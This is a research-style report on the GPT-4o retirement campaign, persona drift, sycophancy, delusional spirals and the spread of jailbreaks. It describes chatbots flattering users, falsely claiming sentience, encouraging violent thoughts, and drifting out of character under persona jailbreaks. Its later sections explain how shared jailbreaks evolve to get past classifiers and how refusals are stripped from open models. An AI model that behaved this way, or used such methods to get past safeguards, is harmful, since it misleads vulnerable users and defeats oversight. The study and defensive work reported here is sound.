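In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the campaign's hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, the first days of the protest. Two people checked every post against ten categories, which could overlap. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. One person who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Most posts, 59%, fitted none of the categories.

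Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. But the difference came almost entirely from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also used the language of rights. This evidence is thin, as Lai partly acknowledges, and people who write that a company forced something on them are already close to making a claim about rights.

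Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined each category and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model at issue, to apply the definitions. It classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyse. About 40% of these included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and 48% included a specific demand. The table ranks the reasons and the demands separately, and a post could count under more than one category.

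| Reason | Share of posts with a reason | Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | More accountability from the company | 46% |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% | Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | An end to changes in its behaviour, such as routing | 21% |
| No equal replacement | 28% | More control over which model they use | 20% |
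| Wider social value | 25% | An end to stigma against its users | 13% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |

Only 9% of the analysed posts asked for access to GPT-4o and nothing else. Many people also wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, give fair notice or stop changing how the model behaved. Just 2% of posts were mainly about switching to another model or service.

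Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, one other person and five AI models have recoded the reasons given in 200 posts, and their agreement was moderate to good. Wu hasn't yet checked the coding of the demands in this way.

A campaign hashtag also attracts people who already support the campaign, so neither sample can show how many users preferred GPT-5 or didn't care. The posts in Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, at most about 6% of GPT-4o's estimated daily users. The average account posted ten times, so a small number of very active people may account for much of the total. People also choose what to say in public, and someone who feels unable to cope without a chatbot may find it easier to write about consumer rights.

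### Whether users read the change correctly

Many campaigners complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. The researchers ran each ten-turn script five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and collected 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities, using guidelines based on clinical psychology.

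| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

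Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments and overlooked its failures because its replies varied more in quality. Its crisis scores varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, but its empathy scores varied only slightly more. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied more than those of either model, yet it didn't gain a following. Keeman and Keeman say this is because few people used o4-mini for conversation.

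The study doesn't show that users imagined the difference. Keeman and Keeman gave all three models a system prompt telling them to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in their usual manner. Every model also scored close to 9 for empathy, so the scale left little room to separate them. The study tested GPT-5-mini through the API, OpenAI's service for programmers, whereas ChatGPT users had been comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 and its successors. The study's GPT-4o may also have differed from the one in ChatGPT, since Wu notes that OpenAI never published a permanent copy of the later ChatGPT version. Nobody compared the AI judge's scores with human experts' ratings, and the scoring software belongs to the first author's company.

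Users were right that the model's manner had changed, because OpenAI had made GPT-5 less validating. Some probably mistook validation for empathy, but Wu's posts also praise GPT-4o's naturalness and understanding of context, which an empathy score only partly covers. The evidence that GPT-5 improved at recognising crises is stronger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

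### What warmth does to accuracy

A company that makes a model warmer to satisfy its users may also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

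The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and the warmer models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The larger increase given in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is not the average across ordinary questions.

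Warmth seems to have caused the extra errors, since fine-tuning three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies did not consistently raise their error rates and sometimes lowered them. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer that relied on those tests could miss the problem. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning. That may matter for OpenAI's later changes, because the company used a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026.

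Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and OpenAI may have found a way to make them warmer without this drawback. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but haven't tried it. Until someone does, developers can't assume that making a model warmer will change only its tone.

### What users won and what they didn't

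OpenAI said users' feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That is credible, though a company has reason to present a commercial decision as a response to its customers. Turley's Code Orange shows that competition and usage figures also gave the company reasons to make such changes, so the protest may have had less influence than its timing suggests.

| What users wanted | What OpenAI did |
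|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Restored it to paying users for about six months, then withdrew it |
| A warmer manner | Made GPT-5.1 warmer and continued to adjust later models |
| Control over tone | Added personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
| No switching in emotional chats | Kept the router, but changed where it sent some conversations |
| Longer notice | Gave two weeks for GPT-4o, and 30 and 90 days for two models it retired later |
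| A permanent copy of the model | Had not released the weights by October 2026 |

Users had the most success when they asked for something OpenAI could add to its current models. Keeping GPT-4o would have meant maintaining an old model whose reputation was also a liability, since several wrongful-death lawsuits mention it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have settled on a replacement either. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

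Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and some users built imitations of it. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT but left older versions available. The campaign was still active eight months after the retirement, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report. That October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights but not its training data or methods, and objected that the company considered the model too old to keep but too valuable to give away. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

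### Real value or harmful attachment

The protesters may have been defending something valuable. Lai quotes a person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who are socially ostracised or neurodivergent might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Wu argues that this value grows as people learn how a model behaves and organise their work or lives around it. A model that is better on average can therefore be a poor replacement for a particular user. The campaigners also gave reasons, often after using the model for a long time, which is better evidence of a considered preference than a click.

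But people's attachment to GPT-4o also made its faults harder to correct. Those who most enjoyed its validation had the most reason to oppose a model that offered less, and OpenAI restored paying users' access within days. In Wu's sample, a fifth of the posts that made demands opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including some safety measures. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

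This could happen without GPT-4o wanting to survive. If training makes a model very good at winning approval, some of its users will defend it. Other products can produce a similar attachment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions reacted with grief to a personality update.

The two accounts could describe different users, or both could be true of the same person. The posts don't show which account fits a given user, because people who lost a valuable tool may write much the same thing as people who lost a harmful companion. Researchers could learn more by following former users for a year to measure how they fared and ask whether they still wanted GPT-4o back, which neither Lai nor Wu did. The campaign's persistence shows that some people's preference for GPT-4o was more than a passing reaction, but harmful attachments can also last.

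### Complaints about later models

OpenAI continued to adjust ChatGPT's manner after January 2026. A February update made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone", three days before GPT-4o's retirement. In March, OpenAI reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, citing user feedback, and then cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe...". A May update made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation. Users accustomed to one default manner therefore had to adapt to another every month or two.

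Some later complaints were that ChatGPT was too familiar. In summer 2026, users noticed it swearing in ordinary conversations. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться* (2026) links this to the model's ability to adapt to the user and notes that it coincided with free users' move to GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. Other users still found ChatGPT too flattering. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tested this in five ways, and the writer thought the results did not match the complaint.

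OpenAI can respond quickly to complaints about tone, but it can also easily overcorrect, as it did with users' names. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT put their names into every reply, so OpenAI told the model to use them less. After GPT-6.2 came out in November, one user reported six conversations in a row in which ChatGPT never used their name, according to 快科技's *用户连续6次对话都没被叫名字！OpenAI承认矫枉过正* (2026). Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected with an instruction to an earlier model. On 8 December, the company was rolling out a fix to make ChatGPT use names naturally again.

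## How a model's persona drifts in conversation

OpenAI changes ChatGPT's default manner for everyone when it releases a new version or rewrites the system prompt. One user can also change how the model behaves within a chat, often without meaning to. Researchers call it persona drift when a model moves away from its trained character during a conversation, even though its weights stay the same.

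### Why fixed weights can show different characters

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text before it, which includes the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The weights determine how it continues any given text, so different texts can bring out different characters. Training after pretraining made the helpful assistant's voice far more likely, but the model can still produce the other voices it learned in pretraining.

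Suppose the model's first reply to the café owner is slightly flattering, and the owner thanks it warmly and asks for more ideas like that. The model now has to continue a conversation between a flattering adviser and a pleased customer, and more flattery fits that conversation better than a sudden warning would.

We can picture persona drift as a running estimate of which character is speaking. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a candid adviser over a flatterer, and the flatterer is three times as likely as the adviser to give a flattering reply. Four flattering replies raise the chance that the speaker is the flatterer from 1% to 45%, and a fifth raises it to 71%. These figures are invented, and a real model doesn't explicitly calculate such odds, but small steps can compound in this way.

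The system prompt also loses influence as a conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises their suggested explanation, attention decay. A model uses attention to weigh earlier text when it chooses the next word, and a longer conversation leaves less attention for the system prompt. A 500-word system prompt makes up half the text after 500 words of conversation, but less than 5% after 10,000.

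Attention decay can explain how a model loses a persona that the system prompt assigned. It explains drift from the default character less well, because that character is in the weights. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that training never fully defines this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. If so, a conversation could also fill some of those gaps.

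### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team looked for a pattern in these numbers that tracks how closely the model's behavior matches its usual assistant persona.

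The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. An AI judge removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They then subtracted the average for all the fully played roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. They named the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis.

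The team also used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which the roles differ most. This direction was similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. The models' default character was very close to the evaluators' end.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues shifted models' activations along it. Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen when instructed to act as a debugger. After a shift away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Larger shifts often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The axis also affected models that had only been through pretraining, where a shift towards the assistant end produced more descriptions of helpful people such as therapists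 and consultants. The assistant therefore seems to be partly built from human characters in the pretraining data.

The team then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user for up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. They drifted when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed them to describe their own experience.

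The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Drift therefore builds on itself less than the flattery example suggests. A model may stay far from the assistant end mainly because the user keeps sending messages that lead there, partly in response to the model's replies. Practical questions can also reverse drift. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it consistently answered unethical requests. After several how-to questions, Qwen returned to its normal range and refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated trials.

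### What harm follows, and how far a limit prevents it

A model can leave its usual character without becoming dangerous. To test whether the two are linked, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played some role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Those that started farther away gave more, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also matters, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

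The axis doesn't directly measure flattery, and a model could probably praise the café plan while remaining a cheerful, helpful assistant. Keeping a model in character protects users from faults that appear when it drifts, but not from faults in the trained character itself.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. At each chosen layer, it applies the rule

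h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and h·v is the model's position along that axis. The limit τ is the minimum position. If τ is 10, the rule leaves a position of 12 unchanged and raises a position of 7 to 10 by adding 3 units in the direction of the assistant. The team set τ at about the position of a typical assistant reply.

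Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% of them working. The team tried many settings and reported the best, which may perform somewhat worse on new tests.

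Capping also helped when the researchers replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user grew more convinced it was developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped version hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, a capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress that the uncapped model had missed.

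Capping may do more harm to abilities that the four tests don't cover, such as fiction and role play, where users may want the model to leave its usual voice. Capped Qwen still accepted the broker's role, though it redirected or refused unethical requests. The three models were also well behind the leading models of the time and did no extended reasoning before answering. Lu and colleagues say that putting capping into a commercial product remains an unsolved problem.

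### When user and model reinforce each other's beliefs

Some real conversations have gone on for much longer than 15 turns. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a 300-hour conversation in which a ChatGPT user became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. One person discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote as its prophet. Another believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

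The team used an AI model to label the messages and compared a sample of its labels with human labels. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, but it's impossible to tell from the logs whether such messages prolonged the conversations or people who talked for longer were more likely to receive them. The researchers chose these users because they had been harmed, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary users.

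The user takes the chatbot's agreement as evidence and writes with more confidence, and the chatbot then continues a more confident text. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated this feedback loop with a user who updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, and found that even this user could spiral into a false belief. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

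For example, suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being right, and there are ten relevant facts. Five each double the odds, and the other five each halve them. If a chatbot tells the user all ten, the user stays at 10%. If it mentions only the five favourable facts, and the user takes them for a fair selection, the user ends up at 78%. The chatbot has told no lies, so checking its statements one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

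### Whether newer models drift less

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations, which OpenAI designed and scored itself. Outside researchers have also found improvement, but it varies by company and type of conversation.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users who had been harmed. A model reads the original chat up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which an AI judge scores. The researchers mostly chose stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so the rates below are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

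| Model | Delusional replies, such as endorsing a delusion | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Other companies' models didn't improve consistently with size or release date. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, wrote messages that deepened a personal relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

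A model with a lower rate can still drift. When the researchers placed 350 earlier messages before the test conversation, failures to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In GPT-5.4, an extra 100 messages raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building replies by about 6, after the researchers accounted for similar behaviour in the earlier replies. The test may also understate the problem in real products, since it leaves out ChatGPT's memory and system prompt.

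More context can also help a model recognise that something is wrong. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with the same escalating conversation, in which a user believes reality is a computer simulation. They tested each model at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116, according to 404 Media. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the conversation got longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more.

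In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a simulated user who slowly becomes psychotic. Four trained raters judged when each model first treated the user's beliefs as a possible mental health problem and when it began to do so consistently. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | First recognised the problem | Recognised it consistently from |
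|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never |

Earlier recognition isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues thought Haiku 4.5 was too quick to treat mild experiences as an illness. Recognition also doesn't guarantee a good response. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the user to spend less time with the chatbot, while the three Claude 4.5 models did so on at least 23 of the 30 days. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have given somewhat different dates.

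Drift can also occur in ordinary work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly of programming, and tested 23 models on one that ran to 1,242 turns. At 12 points, they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler text of similar length. When they asked about its favourite programming language, the model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler.

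This drift was often present at the first point measured and didn't grow steadily. It persisted after compaction, in which the software condenses older parts of a session to save space. A short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models the team tried it on, though control experiments suggest that other short exchanges might work too. A preference for Python is harmless, but in chats without tools, the same long sessions led models to ignore formatting instructions and write longer answers. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning reliably predicted how much it drifted.

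The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in these tests generally handle delusional conversations better than GPT-4o, but there is less evidence that they drift less in other settings. All these studies predate GPT-6.2.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious distress in a given week. More than 800 million people then used ChatGPT each week, according to the newsletter Platformer, so even a very small percentage is many people.

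| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI described these as initial estimates that could change materially. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The company also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and because real cases are rare, the false alarms can outnumber them. If 2 in 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software found both but wrongly flagged 5 others, it would report 0.07% instead of 0.02%.

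Even accurate figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Any product with 800 million users has some who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or follow people from before they started. People can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but the attachment figure doesn't show whether the attachment harmed them or replaced other relationships. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have observed an association but haven't yet established a cause.

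Medical records offer a little more evidence. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The study found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use. In 64% of these cases, the chatbot worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to cause new ones. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of generative AI, so a delusion about a chatbot may not have come from using one.

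Of the 28 linked cases, 24 (86%) appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a span that covers about 57% of the study period. GPT-4o's sycophancy may have contributed, but far more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them. Records from a single medical centre also miss people who never sought care and those whose doctors didn't ask.

### What lasts after a conversation ends

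Drift within a conversation disappears when the user opens a new chat, unless something carries over. Memory is the most direct way this happens. If ChatGPT saves a note that the café owner "has a bold and well-researched plan", the next chat starts with that flattering verdict, which the model may treat as a fact.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of memory with 38 students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten disputes, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with a short memory profile drawn from it.

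| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much greater effect than the conversation it summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer may explain this more than the information about the user does. Conversation length alone may also increase sycophancy. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the student made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic by 15 points and Gemini by 9. The Meta team's profiles of fictional users had also increased unjustified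 agreement, though by less on average.

Turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested in *PersistBench* (2026), but the average failure rate was still about 30%. The AI judge could see the user's memories even when the model couldn't, so it may have counted some accidental agreement as sycophancy. Developers could keep memory's benefits if models ignored or updated memories when appropriate, an ability that *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests. The risk may be greater for personal agents that choose what to save. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) measures sycophancy that such agents write into user profiles or saved skills, where it can affect later tasks.

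Users can also copy a persona from one conversation to another. One person in the chat logs asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Other people post such texts online, where strangers can use them.

Drift could also enter a model's weights if a developer trained on drifted conversations or on the ratings users gave them. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up data shows that users' reactions can change a later model, but none of these studies traced a drifted conversation into a later model's weights. Researchers found that delusional replies rose from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and had fallen by GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's other choices about training and releases could explain both changes.

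## What users share: prompts, altered models and published outputs

Besides texts that bring out a persona, users share prompts for getting around a model's rules, altered copies of models, and the answers chatbots give them. An altered copy or a posted answer can last as long as anyone keeps it.

### How jailbreaks spread

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its developer's rules. People often post their jailbreaks on forums, where others try them and copy only the ones that work. The prompts in circulation can therefore get better at defeating safeguards even if most people who share them never write one.

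Suppose a new jailbreak works half the time and an older one a quarter of the time, and people pass a prompt on whenever it works. Each round of copying doubles the ratio of new prompts to old ones. If the new prompt starts at 1% of the prompts in use, it reaches 56% after seven rounds. The developer then changes the model so that the new prompt works only 5% of the time. The older one is now five times as successful, and after three more rounds the new one is back to about 1%.

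JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote on jailbreak prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and how the site listed the most popular first. People could change their votes, so a prompt could move down the list after a developer blocked it.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of how jailbreaks spread, draws on 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites during ChatGPT's first year. It identifies 1,405 of them as jailbreaks and groups similar ones into 131 "communities". The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared them only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days and produced about nine jailbreaks each, together roughly 18% of the total.

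Five of these prompts got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer about 95% of the questions that OpenAI's rules forbade, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. People shared most jailbreaks on Discord and Reddit until August 2023, but from September more than 75% appeared on websites that collect prompts.

Shen and colleagues counted 13,500 accounts in Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks. The forum had grown to more than 229,000 by the time Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Many members then moved to Discord.

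Most people who try to get around a refusal don't seem to have harmful aims. In 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to get information. This definition is broad and may have included people who politely rephrased a question.

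Shared jailbreaks now seem to work much less often. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that prompts from Discord, where 43% of the jailbreaks first appeared, succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, a site for sharing code. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 95% from 2023, which describes only the most effective prompts. But *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) also found that chatbots' answers became less toxic over time, while users' attempts stayed about as complex as before. Safeguards therefore appear to have improved faster than the prompts, at least those from ordinary users.

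### How developers respond to shared jailbreaks

A developer can train a model to refuse known jailbreaks, or have a separate classifier check each message before it reaches the model. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusals may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller, and the developer can update it every week.

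Users can try to get around both defences. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 48% of the time, and slightly altered versions worked up to 86% of the time. Users who kept trying variants would soon have found and shared the ones that worked.

Classifiers also become outdated. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and trained a classifier on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The team then retrained it every week on new prompts, using its own predictions as labels, so nobody had to label anything after the first month. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

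Weekly retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the classifier could usually recognise the latest variants from earlier ones. But if it labelled a completely new kind of jailbreak harmless, it would then be trained on that wrong label. To catch such cases, the team tested whether a suspicious prompt made a model answer other questions that it should refuse. This test missed more jailbreaks overall but found some that the classifier hadn't.

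These results probably overstate how well the classifier would work in practice. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt their prompts to it. They also simulated part of the spread by sampling prompts from JailbreakChat in proportion to their votes, so a real developer might face more sudden changes.

Jailbreaks can also affect people who never use them. If a service receives 10 million harmless messages a day, a jailbreak filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly block 10,000 of them, and one with a rate of 1% would block 100,000. Training a model to refuse jailbreaks may also teach it to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Sharing jailbreaks would then make the model more cautious for everyone, which is the opposite of what the people sharing them wanted.

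### Open models with their refusals removed

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people often remove the model's tendency to refuse requests and publish the result as an "uncensored" version, mostly on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored versions published there between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, which can run on ordinary computers, and 547 models that blend an uncensored version with something else.

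These total 12,182 entries, or just under 0.5% of the 2.67 million public models that *Learning From the Best* (2026) found on the site on 28 February 2026. The count is approximate because 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the entries and didn't check GPT-5's accuracy against human judgments. The count also excludes other sites and private copies.

Production accelerated in November 2025, when a new tool let people do with a single command what had previously required some knowledge of a model's internals. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups making them from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

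The best download figures are slightly older. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total, and a typical uncensored model probably has far fewer downloads than the average. Download counts also overstate the number of users, because one person or program can download the same model many times.

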